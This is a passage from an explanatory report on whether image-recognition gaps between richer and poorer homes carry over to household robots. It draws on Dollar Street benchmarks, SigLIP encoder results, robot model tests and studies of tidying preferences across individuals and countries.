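| Dollar Street | 291 | 5 |
| COCO | 80 | 2 |
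| YFCC100M (objects only) | 325 | 1 |
| GeoDE | 40 | 0 |

Thirty-four of the objects were in none of the lists, and another 33 were in only one. Longer lists included more of the objects. Training with these labels wouldn't reward a model for telling a calabash from any other bowl, and testing with them wouldn't show a developer whether it could. A dataset can still contain pictures of calabashes without having a label for them, and the researchers' matching may have missed some objects listed under a synonym.

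The researchers also used the atlas to test how much the wording matters. For each label, they had CLIP rank every Dollar Street photograph by how well it fitted the word. For example, if 100 photographs had the label "stove", they took CLIP's top 100 and calculated what share of the labelled stoves from richer homes, and what share of those from poorer homes, it included. They then repeated the test using the description of the function instead of the label.

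Describing an object's function instead of naming it reduced CLIP's gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points. For SigLIP 2, a model released in 2025, the reduction was 11 points. Neither model had any extra training, so part of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When given the function, CLIP could find some stoves in poor homes that it had missed when given the word "stove".

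However, CLIP found fewer of the right photographs overall when given only the function. For example, it returned pictures of cooking utensils when asked for an object that cleans dishes. A gap can shrink because a model gets worse in rich homes, without any improvement in poorer ones. Descriptions that combined the label and the function, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. With these, CLIP found markedly more of the right photographs from poorer homes and only slightly fewer from richer ones.

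### How much of the gap is about income?

Poorer homes in Dollar Street differ from richer ones in ways other than income, and some of these differences could affect the scores.

Photo resolution probably doesn't explain the gap. Regional averages ranged only from 9.4 to 11.5 megapixels, and Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between a photo's resolution and whether models recognised the object. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) also concludes that resolution is unlikely to matter. Focus and framing are harder to rule out. *DIG In* (2023), a study of image generators, points out that Dollar Street sets no minimum size for the object in a picture, so some objects may be tiny. But the success of fine-tuning suggests that these problems don't explain most of the gap.

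Region and income are much harder to separate. Gustafson and colleagues counted the photographs in each combination, using the same income bands as the DINO tests:

| Region | Low income | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

More than half of the African photographs come from low-income homes, and none of the European ones do. The widening gap that Richards and colleagues found between Europe and Africa is therefore partly a gap between rich and poor. The test on Indian photographs and Greene and colleagues' analysis of family income are both evidence that income has an effect separately from region. Comparing homes with the same income on different continents would similarly test the effect of region, and the table has enough medium-income photographs to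 attempt this.

Many of the poor homes are also remote. *DIG In* describes its focus as low-income, remote places, and Greene and colleagues found that models did better on photographs from more urban countries. A poor family in a large city may own more of the factory-made goods that models recognise, so results from rural homes could exaggerate the problem for poor families in cities.

The 16,073 Dollar Street photographs in the DINOv2 test came from only 289 households, or about 56 per household. If one family's kitchen is unusually dark, dozens of photographs may be too. DeVries and colleagues had an average of about five homes per country, so a country's score could depend heavily on which families agreed to take part. The comparisons by income are more reliable, because each income group combines homes from many countries.

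## Do these recognition gaps carry over to robots?

Some of the gap probably carries over to robots, but the evidence is indirect. To measure it, researchers would have to run the same robot in homes chosen to differ by country or income. The tests of π0.5 and π0.7 in unfamiliar homes measured how well robots cope with new rooms and objects but did not compare homes in this way, so any conclusion about poorer homes drawn from them is an inference.

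The case that these gaps carry over to robots is strongest for finding the right object, because robots get their vision encoders from models trained on web pictures. It is weaker for gripping and moving things, which depend less on knowing what an object is. A robot can also fail in an unfamiliar home for reasons unrelated to recognition, such as a latch it can't open.

### How web pictures reach a robot

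π0, the model that came before π0.5, started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google. PaliGemma's vision encoder is SigLIP, which Google trained on pictures and text from the web. If SigLIP was worse at recognising objects in poorer homes, π0 started with the same weakness before its robot training began.

Newer robot models also build on SigLIP. π0.7's encoder came from Gemma 3 and is a version of SigLIP. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 started from a vision-language model with a SigLIP 2 encoder.

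In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) tested both generations of the encoder on about 21,000 Dollar Street photographs. They used the 96 categories that Gaviria Rojas and colleagues had matched to ImageNet, and gave the models no extra training. The income gap in the table is the largest difference in accuracy between income groups, in percentage points.

| Encoder size and image width | Accuracy, SigLIP | Accuracy, SigLIP 2 | Income gap, SigLIP | Income gap, SigLIP 2 |
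|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters, 256 pixels | 50.3% | 54.2% | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| 303 million, 256 pixels | 52.1% | 55.2% | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| 400 million, 224 pixels | 55.1% | 55.4% | 30.5 | 29.7 |
| 400 million, 384 pixels | 56.3% | 56.6% | 29.2 | 28.1 |
| 1 billion, 384 pixels | No such model | 57.2% | No such model | 28.3 |

The new version narrowed the gap by at most about a point, and making the encoder more than ten times larger did little more. The 400-million-parameter rows are the most relevant to robots because π0.7's encoder is that size.

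After ten examples per region, the 303-million-parameter version of SigLIP 2 identified the region of 44.4% of photographs in GeoDE, up from 36.2% for its predecessor. So the encoder captures more of how homes differ in appearance between regions, but this has hardly helped it name objects in poorer homes.

The training data may be part of the reason. SigLIP 2 was trained on a collection of 10 billion images with text in 109 languages, but 90% of the training pairs came from English-language pages. Tschannen and colleagues chose this mixture following the advice in *No Filter* (2024), which compared encoders trained on English data with encoders trained on lightly filtered multilingual data. Language is only a rough guide to whose homes the pictures show, since many Indian and Nigerian websites are in English.

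Some of the gap also comes from the wording of the test, since SigLIP 2's gap shrank when Nwatu and colleagues described an object's use instead of naming it. People usually ask a robot for things by name, which is closer to the version of the test with the larger gap.

Training on web data helps a robot find unfamiliar kinds of object. When Black and colleagues trained π0.5 without that data, it did worse at this task. Web data should help least with objects that rarely appear online, such as a calabash or a charcoal stove.

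π0.7 can also draw on web pictures in a second way. A separate image generator, which started from a model trained on web data, can draw what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later, and the robot moves to match the drawing. Ai and colleagues found these drawings critical when they asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what its training data showed. In a kitchen unlike most of those online, the generator might draw the wrong next step, such as a hand reaching for a tap that isn't there. That is a guess, because the experiments did not compare types of home.

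### A small gap can grow over a whole chore

Most chores involve several steps, and a robot may have to get all of them right. If a chore has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the chore is

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

Suppose a robot doing a five-step chore completes each step 95% of the time in one home and 85% of the time in another. It finishes the whole chore 77% of the time in the first ($0.95^5$) and 44% in the second ($0.85^5$). A 10-point gap at each step becomes a 33-point gap in finished chores.

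These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one cause, such as poor light, makes all five steps fail in the same attempts, the gap does not grow at all. It also stays small if the robot can try a failed step again:

| Assumption | First home | Second home | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps | 77% | 44% | 33 |
| Ten independent steps | 60% | 20% | 40 |
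| Five steps, all succeeding or failing together | 95% | 85% | 10 |
| Five independent steps, each with one retry | 99% | 89% | 10 |

The last row assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. That is reasonable if a cup slips out of the gripper, but much less so if the robot has mistaken soap for food, because it will probably make the same mistake when it looks again. Recognition errors may therefore be harder to recover from than clumsy movements.

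Scoring that gives credit for each completed step, as Black and colleagues' does, can hide this growth. A robot that could carry on after a failed step would score about 95% in the first home and 85% in the second, even though the first family would find the chore finished far more often.

### Problems that photographs can't reveal

A model can recognise a cupboard but fail to identify whether its latch lifts, slides or turns. Black and colleagues report that π0.5 had persistent problems with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open. These failures happened in homes probably much like those in the training data. A home with hooks, bolts or swollen wooden doors could cause more of them.

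Other fittings also need different movements. A robot that has learned to lift a lever tap may fail to open a stiff one that needs several turns. An electric hob turns on with a knob, but a gas ring may need a match, and a charcoal stove needs feeding and fanning. A long-handled broom suits a robot that works at standing height, but a short broom has to be used close to the floor.

Work at floor level is a problem for the robot's body as well as its training. π0.5's robots have a wheeled base and two arms that a lift raises and lowers. That suits counters and tables, but a family that chops vegetables and washes dishes on the floor would need the arms to reach much lower and work there for longer. A wheeled robot also needs a fairly level floor and enough room to turn, which it might not have in a room where several people sleep on mats.

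Power cuts could stop a robot from charging and can also cut its connection to the computer that runs its model. In *EgoVerse* (2026), a project that collects first-person video for robots, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues ran their humanoid robot's model on a remote server. A robot designed this way would stop working whenever the home lost its internet connection, even if it recognised the kitchen well.

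Apart from those involving handles and cabinets, these problems are predictions based on how the robots work, and image recognition tests would not detect any of them. A robot's performance gap could therefore be larger than the recognition gap, and could exist even if its vision encoder worked equally well everywhere.

### Why the recognition gap might matter less to a robot

Gripping an object depends more on its shape than on its name. A robot that has never encountered a calabash can pick one up as it would any other round bowl, and it doesn't need to know what the object is called if it has been told to clear everything off the table. A labeling test counts mistakes that wouldn't affect how the robot does this task.

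This argument works less well when the robot has to choose an object or decide how to use it. A robot told to "bring me the soap" has to find the soap. If it is washing up in a home without a sink, it has to use a basin instead, and it can't tell from shape alone which basin the family uses for rinsing.

Many robots also have a camera on each wrist, which mostly shows the gripper and whatever is directly in front of it. An unusual background, which Gustafson and colleagues linked to some of CLIP's mistakes, takes up less of that picture than of a household photograph. But π0.5 also uses wider views. It uses all four of its cameras to choose the next step, and the forward camera and two wrist cameras to control its movements. Unfamiliar surroundings could still lead it to choose the wrong step, even if the close-up views then help it to grip.

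Finally, robot training can change the encoder. Richards and colleagues greatly reduced the regional gap in an image model by retraining only its last layer on Dollar Street photographs, so training on recordings from varied homes might also reduce the gap in a robot. Training on recordings from a narrow range of homes could widen it, because the model might lose some of what it learned from the web.

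*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this loss could happen. The part of the model that produces movements usually starts with random parameters. Each robot recording contains many images but only one instruction, so this part can learn to choose movements from the images and largely ignore the words. As training adjusts the rest of the model to suit this part, the model can get worse at understanding language.

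Designers can block these adjustments. In π0.7, errors from the part that produces movements don't alter the vision-language model. But Ai and colleagues still train that model on robot data by having it predict movements in a coded form, so it still changes.

Blocking the adjustments may not be enough, or even necessary. In simulated tests, Xu and colleagues found no obvious benefit from blocking them alone. Their method, APT, first trains the movement-producing part on images without instructions, and it worked best overall when they then let the whole model change. So a robot's encoder may still have the gap published for SigLIP, or robot training may have removed it. A researcher could check by running the Dollar Street test on the encoder before and after robot training.

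### Can robots handle unfamiliar objects?

In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured recognition separately from movement in 50 simulated tasks. In most, a robot arm had to put one object on another. The researchers recorded whether the gripper came close to the right object at any point, whether it grasped the object, and whether it finished the task. They ran each task three times in each of 24 arrangements.

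An object counted as unfamiliar if it didn't appear in BridgeData V2, the dataset used to prepare most of the models for the test. These are the results for a version of π0 that had been pre-trained on other robot data and then trained further on that dataset:

| Type of task | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
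| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 93.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% |
| Unfamiliar object to put it on | 100% | 66.1% | 24.4% |
| Both objects unfamiliar | 84.7% | 56.9% | 21.5% |
| Familiar objects in an unfamiliar combination | 93.4% | 61.1% | 39.6% |

The robot usually went to the right object, even an unfamiliar one, but often failed to complete the task. When only the destination was unfamiliar, it approached the right object every time but finished about half as often as in the original tasks. If this pattern holds in real homes, better recognition alone would fix only a small share of the failures.

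However, the measure of approach is lenient, because the gripper only has to pass near the right object once. The tasks also vary in difficulty. A second version of π0, which started from PaliGemma and was trained on robot data only from BridgeData V2, completed 75.7% of tasks with two unfamiliar objects, compared with 68.1% of the original tasks. Unfamiliarity itself can't have made the tasks easier, so some of the new objects were probably easier to handle.

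More importantly, many of the unfamiliar objects were new only in the robot training. They included a Coke can, a keyboard and a wheel, which are common in web pictures, so the vision-language model could recognise them from its earlier training. A Nepalese charpai or a clay pot used as a refrigerator might be missing from the robot data and rare in web pictures too, in which case the model would have learned much less about it beforehand.

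Recognition did fail when similar objects were present. In some tasks, the robot had to use common sense to identify an object with a misleading one nearby, such as an orange beside a carton of orange juice. The first version of π0 approached the right object only 38.9% of the time in these tasks, compared with 89.5% in common-sense tasks without a misleading object. A crowded shelf in a small kitchen could cause similar confusion.

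Xu and colleagues tested real robots, which picked up a named object from several on a table and put it in or on a named container. They trained both π0.5 and APT on 30 demonstrations of the task, then made the test progressively less familiar:

| Test | π0.5 | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 27 of 30 (90%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Unfamiliar objects | 11 of 20 (55%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Unfamiliar objects and containers | 9 of 20 (45%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
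| Unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings | 16 of 40 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

Most of π0.5's decline came with the unfamiliar objects. New surroundings lowered its success by only another five points, which could easily be chance with so few attempts. The robot sometimes failed to pick up the right object and sometimes took the wrong one. In a more cluttered version of the test, it often confused unfamiliar objects of similar colours, such as an aubergine and a grape.

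Recognition plays a larger role in these real-world results than in the simulated ones. The gap can also depend on the training method, since APT lost much less accuracy with the same 30 demonstrations. The team that developed APT also ran the comparison, so an independent test might find a smaller difference. All the tests used tabletops and items such as fruit, vegetables and plates, so they provide little evidence of how robots would perform in a kitchen with different equipment.

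### How well do robots work in unfamiliar homes?

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. They told the robot to put dishes in a sink, things in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and it worked out the steps itself. Many of these chores took two to five minutes. The robot succeeded consistently and did about as well as in the mock homes where the team ran most of its experiments.

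The results don't include the country the three homes were in or their residents' incomes. The homes were probably in the United States, where Physical Intelligence is based. Each had a sink, drawers and enough space for a wheeled robot, so the test used new homes of a type the robot had already been trained on.

The mock-home experiment with 3 to 104 training locations is the best evidence that a robot can overcome unfamiliar surroundings. Every version trained on the same amount of data, so the improvement came from the variety of locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test rooms, so an unfamiliar home of a familiar type does not necessarily put a robot at much of a disadvantage.

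But a model trained only on the recordings from the 104 locations did much worse. π0.5 had also learned from other data, including recordings from lighter, fixed arms in a wider range of homes and from many robots in laboratories. Homes beyond those 104 locations therefore contributed to the result, and a team that recorded in 104 homes in Lagos without the other data shouldn't expect to match it.

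Additional training locations also helped less with some objects than others. Black and colleagues asked the robot to pick up named items from a kitchen counter and put them in a drawer or sink. As the number of locations grew, it improved faster with new examples of familiar kinds of object than with kinds missing from its robot data. A robot could therefore become very good with new mugs while improving more slowly with a calabash. Adding more homes of the same type might even widen the performance gap between homes, as better image models widened the gap between Europe and Africa in Richards and colleagues' study.

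Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as to tidy objects, open furniture or wipe up a spill. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 did. Again, the researchers chose the rooms because they were new to the robot, and did not compare types of household.

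They also report that success is often above 90% on tasks in the training data, but between 60% and 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. The figures suggest what might happen if an unfamiliar home requires a new task, such as washing up with two basins. But they are not results from new homes, and the new tasks tested were things like spinning a desk fan and wiping headphones.

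π0.7's results with new equipment are more encouraging. It scooped rice into a rice cooker although nobody had collected robot data for that task. It also learned to load a sweet potato into an air fryer from spoken-style instructions, with a person telling it to pick up the potato, open the air fryer and so on. The researchers then used these instructions to train the part of the system that chooses each step, and the robot could do the task alone about as well as with a coach. A family could perhaps teach a robot to use its stove in the same way, without steering the arms or recording new movements.

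The air fryer wasn't completely new, though, because similar appliances appeared in the human video and in datasets from other teams. The instructions also relied on movements the robot could already make, such as picking up and opening. Telling a robot to fan the charcoal won't help if it has never learned that movement.

Variety in the training data contributed to these abilities. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the widest range of tasks, π0.7 did much worse on short new tasks than when they removed a random 20%, even though both versions had the same amount of data. This agrees with DROID's results, but the variety here was in tasks, and a team could add many tasks in one well-equipped kitchen.

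### EgoVerse: more people than places

First-person video includes more kinds of home than robot recordings do, so it could help robots cope with homes that no robot has worked in. EgoVerse tests part of this idea by combining a large video collection with trials on real robots.

The collection has 1,362 hours of video covering 1,965 tasks, in about 80,000 recordings. The universities' part is small but carefully controlled, while two companies supplied almost all of the rest:

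| Part of EgoVerse | Hours | Share | Recordings | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratories | 75 | 5.5% | 2,385 | 6 |
| First company | 1,035 | 76.1% | 72,993 | 1,898 |
| Second company | 250 | 18.4% | 3,128 | 45 |

Cooking, cleaning and laundry account for 492 hours, or 36% of the total. Logistics, which includes a lot of filling, sealing and packing, is the largest single category at 209 hours. Hardware work such as unscrewing and soldering takes up another 92 hours.

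Punamiya and colleagues count 2,087 people but only 240 scenes, or almost nine people per scene. If most of them had filmed in their own homes, there should be far more scenes. Many probably worked in shared places that the companies provided, like the staged homes in Karur. The subtitle describes the video as coming from around the world, but the database has no field for country or income, only for the person, the laboratory or company, the scene and the objects.

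The companies also removed some of the differences between people by instructing them to keep their hands in view, avoid hesitating and use a consistent method for each part of a task. This makes the video easier for a robot to learn from but less useful as a record of how different households do their chores.

The researchers used only the universities' video for the robot trials. People at four laboratories, at Georgia Tech, Stanford, UC San Diego and ETH Zürich, recorded six tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a grocery bag, in a space of about 40 by 60 centimetres. Each laboratory used 8 to 12 scenes per task and bought its own objects.

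The team trained three different robots: two pairs of arms mounted in different ways, and a humanoid with five-fingered hands. For each task, the training combined three things:

- between 100 and 360 robot demonstrations
- eight hours of human video from the four laboratories
- two hours of matched human video, showing people doing the task with the same objects and in the same place as the robot

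Each robot then made 20 attempts at a task in familiar conditions and 20 with unfamiliar objects, half of those at an unfamiliar table. Adding human video generally improved the scores, by up to 30%, in both sets of conditions. The improvement is more convincing because it appeared on different robots in different laboratories.

One robot got worse at packing groceries when it was also trained on human video. The people in the video opened the bag with both hands before filling it, while the robot's demonstrations used one gripper to hold the bag open and the other to fill it. Punamiya and colleagues suspect that the two methods conflicted, though they also think the robot's body forced it to work differently. If they are right, adding video from more households could sometimes hurt performance, because households may do the same chore differently.

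Neither eight hours of varied video nor the matched video produced a significant improvement on its own. Adding two hours of varied video to two hours of matched video helped, and adding eight helped more. The researchers think the model learns from the matched video how a person's movements correspond to the robot's, and can then use the varied video.

This suggests that cheap video from Indian or Nigerian homes may not be enough to prepare a robot for them. Someone may also need to bring a robot into such a home, or build a replica of one, and record people and robots doing the same tasks there. Kareer and colleagues' video was also closely matched to their robot recordings.

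The need for matched video may partly reflect the models the EgoVerse team chose, and a large VLA might need less matching. The EgoVerse robots used a fairly small model with a simple image encoder and no language model, and learned each task from at most a few hours of robot data. Kareer and colleagues found that human video helped only once a model had trained on varied robot data, which the EgoVerse models lacked.

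### What the scene-diversity experiment measured

Punamiya and colleagues also tested whether it is better to record more people, more places or more hours. One laboratory filmed 16 people in 16 scenes, folding clothes and putting a cup on a saucer. The team trained models on different parts of this video and measured how well they predicted a person's hand movements in recordings they hadn't trained on. No robot took part. The error for each recording is

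$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert \hat{a}_t - a_t \rVert^2$$

where $a_t$ is the person's recorded movement at moment $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the model's prediction, $T$ is the number of moments and $D$ is the number of values that describe each movement. A lower error means the model's prediction was closer to what the person did.

As the number of training scenes rose from 1 to 16, error in unfamiliar scenes generally fell for both tasks. For folding clothes, new scenes helped most when there was little video. Once the models had a moderate amount, more video from the same scenes added little, but new scenes still helped. If this holds for robots, a company that can afford 1,000 hours of video should film in many homes instead of asking a few people to film for months.

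Training on more people also helped, but less reliably. With two hours of video from one scene, models trained on 16 people predicted a new person's movements better than models trained on one person. But when the researchers varied people and scenes together, using eight people instead of four improved predictions for folding clothes and made them slightly worse for the cup and saucer. The differences in how people place a cup may not be useful to learn from.

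Prediction error is a weak substitute for a robot trial, because a robot can fold a shirt well with movements quite unlike the recorded person's, and it can miss a cup's handle because of an error of a few millimetres. Punamiya and colleagues say that robot trials are still needed to find out whether the benefit of more scenes carries over to robots. The test scenes came from the other laboratories in the project, so the experiment compared one set of university recordings with another and did not test whether the models could predict how someone folds clothes on a sleeping mat.

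## Do households want chores done differently?

People differ greatly in where they want things kept at home, and a robot that learns one person's preferences can do much better than one that treats everyone alike. Researchers have measured this mainly for tidying, and mainly by comparing individuals. There is much less evidence on how preferences differ between countries or between rich and poor households.

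### How a habit becomes a default

A robot that learns by imitation treats the most common way of doing a chore as the right way. Suppose that in 90% of washing-up demonstrations people leave the dishes on a drying rack, and in the other 10% they dry them and put them on a shelf. If nothing the robot sees or hears tells it what a particular household wants, training sets the probability $q$ of using the rack to maximise

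$$0.9\log q + 0.1\log(1-q)$$

This is highest when $0.9/q = 0.1/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.9$. The model therefore reproduces the proportions in its data. The robot might then always take the most likely action, or it might choose at random and use the rack nine times in ten. This is how often each robot would do what the household wants:

| Households | Always uses the rack | Uses the rack 90% of the time |
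|---|---|---|
| One that wants the rack | 100% | 90% |
| One that wants the shelf | 0% | 10% |
| A region where 90% want the rack | 90% | 82% |
| A region where 30% want the rack | 30% | 34% |

If a test checks only that the dishes are clean and out of the sink, both robots score 100% in every row. A developer who measured preferences only in the region where 90% of households want the rack would choose the robot that always uses it, and households that want the shelf would never have their dishes put there.

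A robot has some information about the home it works in. If people who shelve their dishes usually don't own a rack, a model can learn to check for a rack. This doesn't help in a kitchen that has both a rack and shelves. The most common method in the training data also may not be the most common in households, because companies often tell the people they pay to record chores how to do them.

### How much do people disagree about tidying?

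The largest survey of this kind concerned groceries. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) asked 1,284 people online whether they would keep pairs of items, such as pasta and tomato sauce, on the same shelf. They could answer yes, maybe or no, and gave 37,597 answers about 179 pairs.

They predicted each person's answers with collaborative filtering, the method that websites use to recommend films. The predicted answer of person $j$ about pair $i$ is

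$$\hat r_{ij} = \mu + b_i + b_j + s_i^{\top} t_j$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all answers, $b_i$ is how much more than average people keep that pair together, and $b_j$ is how much this person tends to group things. The last term represents the person's own taste, which the program works out from people who gave similar answers.

When the researchers predicted the average answer for everyone, they were exactly right 49.8% of the time. When the program had 12 of a person's answers, it was right 64.6% of the time. Both methods mistook a yes for a no, or the reverse, in under 3% of predictions, and most errors involved a "maybe". A robot still has to choose where to put each object, so even disagreements that seem mild matter. Some of the disagreement may come from careless answers, which are common in online surveys.

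An average arrangement can also suit nobody. In *My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021), 75 people arranged objects in a 3D simulator, in scenes that included a dining table and an office desk. The researchers trained a program on 67 of them and tested it on the other eight. Its predictions of where a person would put a fork were off by 1.2 centimetres on average, compared with 15.1 centimetres for the average position across the other users. The program found separate clusters of left-handed and right-handed people, so the average fork position was probably somewhere between the two sides of the plate. For the plate, the average position was slightly more accurate than the personalised prediction.

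The eight test users also rated whole layouts from 0 to 10. For the table and desk, personalised layouts averaged about 9.0, and neat layouts that ignored the user's preferences averaged 7.4. All eight users ranked the personalised layouts higher. But 7.4 is still a decent score, and a robot that is merely neat might satisfy many people.

Kitchens and bathrooms hold many more kinds of object. In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) covered 268 of them, from forks to antidepressants. They asked 372 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to sort a room's surfaces and furniture into places where an object belongs, places where it might be lying in an untidy house, and places where it would never be. Ten workers judged each combination of object and room.

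Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For about 90% of the data, agreement was fair to moderate (usually 0.2 to 0.6). Even this overstates agreement, because they first dropped the two answers in every ten that agreed least with the rest. People agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment than about fruit, medicine and packaged food.

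The researchers told participants they wanted to capture the diversity in people's preferences, but their main score counts a place as correct only if more than half of the participants chose it. If 60% choose the cupboard for a sauce and 40% choose the fridge, the score counts putting it in the fridge as a mistake. A less strict score gives credit according to the share of people who agree, but a robot still scores highest by following the majority.

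*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) tested what a robot gains from a few examples of where things go. Its 96 tidying scenarios each had two to five places to put things and a set of preferences, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. A language model that used only common sense put 45.6% of new objects in the right place. When it was given two examples for each place and summarised them as a rule, it placed 91.2% correctly. A real robot using this method put away 85% of 240 objects correctly.

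The jump from 45.6% to 91.2% shows that a language model can learn a household's rule quickly. It doesn't show how often common sense fails in real homes, because the researchers deliberately included varied preferences. They also had 40 people compare the robot's choices with another method's, but asked them which choice best fitted the preferences in the scenario, not how they would tidy their own homes.

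### When is it worth learning a person's habits?

Researchers have recently tried to identify which preferences a robot needs to learn. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied robots looking for mislaid objects. They asked 200 people where they keep 15 everyday items and had them rate from 1 to 5 how fixed each item's place is. Toothbrushes, washing-up liquid, pillows and blankets had the most fixed places, while phone chargers moved around.

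The robot's estimate of which room to search combines the habits of people in general with a prediction based on the resident's personality:

$$\hat p = \alpha\,\hat p_{\text{person}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p_{\text{everyone}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{4.3-\rho}{4.3-3.8}$$

Here $\rho$ is a score for how fixed the object's place is, and $\alpha$ stays between 0 and 1. An object with a score of 4.0 gets a weight of 0.6 on the personal prediction, and one with 4.3 or more gets a weight of 0. In blind comparisons of the two kinds of prediction, people preferred the personal one mainly for objects without a fixed place.

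This rule saves effort, but it depends on who answered the survey. For toothbrushes, it relies entirely on the general pattern, which would be a poor guide in the Dollar Street homes that have no bathroom. An object kept in the same place in every surveyed home can be kept somewhere else in homes the survey missed.

Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, looked at people's reasons. Their 63 participants arranged objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then answered questions about their choices. The researchers distinguished four considerations: whether an object fits the space, whether it is easy to reach, whether it is near things used with it, and whether other people would expect to find it there. A program then scores each possible arrangement $X$ as

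$$R(X) = w_1 f_1(X) + w_2 f_2(X) + w_3 f_3(X) + w_4 f_4(X)$$

where each $f$ measures one consideration and each weight $w$ is how much the user cares about it. Using participants' weights, the program produced arrangements close to their own.

The weights are personal, but a language model generates the score for what other people would expect. For someone who cares about convention, that score may not match what their neighbours expect. Fashae and colleagues acknowledge that tastes may vary between cultures, but argue that basic rules of safety and social behaviour, such as keeping cleaning chemicals away from food, vary less.

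Other work deals with narrower problems, such as identifying which of several similar cups belongs to the person who says "bring my cup." Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, found that existing VLAs struggle with this. Their method compares the robot's camera image with a few photographs of the cup and marks the matching cup in the image, without retraining the model.

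A robot may also need to leave some objects where they are. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) presents a system that learns when a user would not want an object put away, and queries a language model when its prediction is uncertain. A language model also generated the test data, so the data may lack habits that are rarely described online.

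### Do the differences come from individuals or cultures?

The tidying studies are good evidence that individuals differ. Abdo and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both mention cultural background as a likely cause, but neither team's results compare cultures. The people who took part were mostly those whom researchers could reach easily:

| Study | Participants | How researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
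| Abdo and colleagues | 1,284 for groceries | An online crowdsourcing service |
| Kapelyukh and Johns | 75 | A link on social media |
| Kant and colleagues | 372 | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Wu and colleagues | 40 | The authors' own institutions, all American |
| Fashae and colleagues | 63 | The survey website Prolific and institutional networks; English speakers only |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 200 | Prolific |

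Some studies still use small university samples. *Pack It My Way* (2026), which studied robots that pack containers the way a resident wants, recruited 12 people from a local university, with an average age of 24.

Large differences between individuals don't rule out large differences between countries. Suppose 70% of households in one country want their dishes on a rack, compared with 30% in another of the same size. A single default for both countries would suit half of all households, and separate defaults would suit 70%. But most of the variation would still be inside each country:

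$$\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{total variance}} = \underbrace{0.21}_{\text{within countries}} + \underbrace{0.04}_{\text{between countries}}$$

In this invented example, a household's country explains only 16% of the variation, even though the most popular choice reverses from one country to the other. Researchers who recruited people in only one of the countries would find plenty of disagreement but would miss the reversal.

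Robotics researchers seldom have the data to check for such differences. *Not Only WEIRD but “Uncanny”?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. Only 259 stated where they took place. Some of these used more than one country, giving 272 locations in total. Western countries accounted for 74.6% of the locations. The United States had 112 and Japan had 42. Of the 31 countries involved, all but India, Lebanon, China and Mexico were high-income.

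Even fewer studies, 68, gave the number of participants of each nationality. Seaborn and colleagues compared each country's share of these participants with its share of the world's population:

$$\psi = \frac{\text{country's share of participants}}{\text{country's share of world population}}$$

A value of 1 means a country is represented in proportion to its size. The United States had a value of 14.95 and Japan 8.15, compared with 0.12 for China and 0.10 for India. These figures could change a lot if more studies reported nationality. Participants were also highly educated in 239 of the 270 studies that clearly reported education, so poorer households are probably scarce even within the countries studied most.

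### What do surveys across countries show?

Most cross-national surveys ask whether people would accept a robot or AI system, not how they would want it to do a chore. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) used data from 30,994 people in 35 countries on which socially important roles they would hand over to AI. The paper reports a "robust hierarchy", with people consistently more willing to hand over some roles than others. This suggests agreement between countries about roles in society, which may have little to do with household chores. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) comes closer to housework. It asked 345 people in Germany and Japan about a cleaning robot, but one that works in public places.

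The American survey behind BEHAVIOR-1K asked about chores, but no other country has a comparable survey. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest comparison. It asked 65 AI specialists in Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on 17 domestic tasks could be automated. The forecasts date from 2020 and 2021, before the current generation of robot models, so they are more useful for comparing the countries than for predicting progress.

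| Task | Share of time that could be automated within ten years |
|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 59% |
| Washing dishes | 47% |
| Cooking | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 44% |
| Caring for an adult | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 21% |

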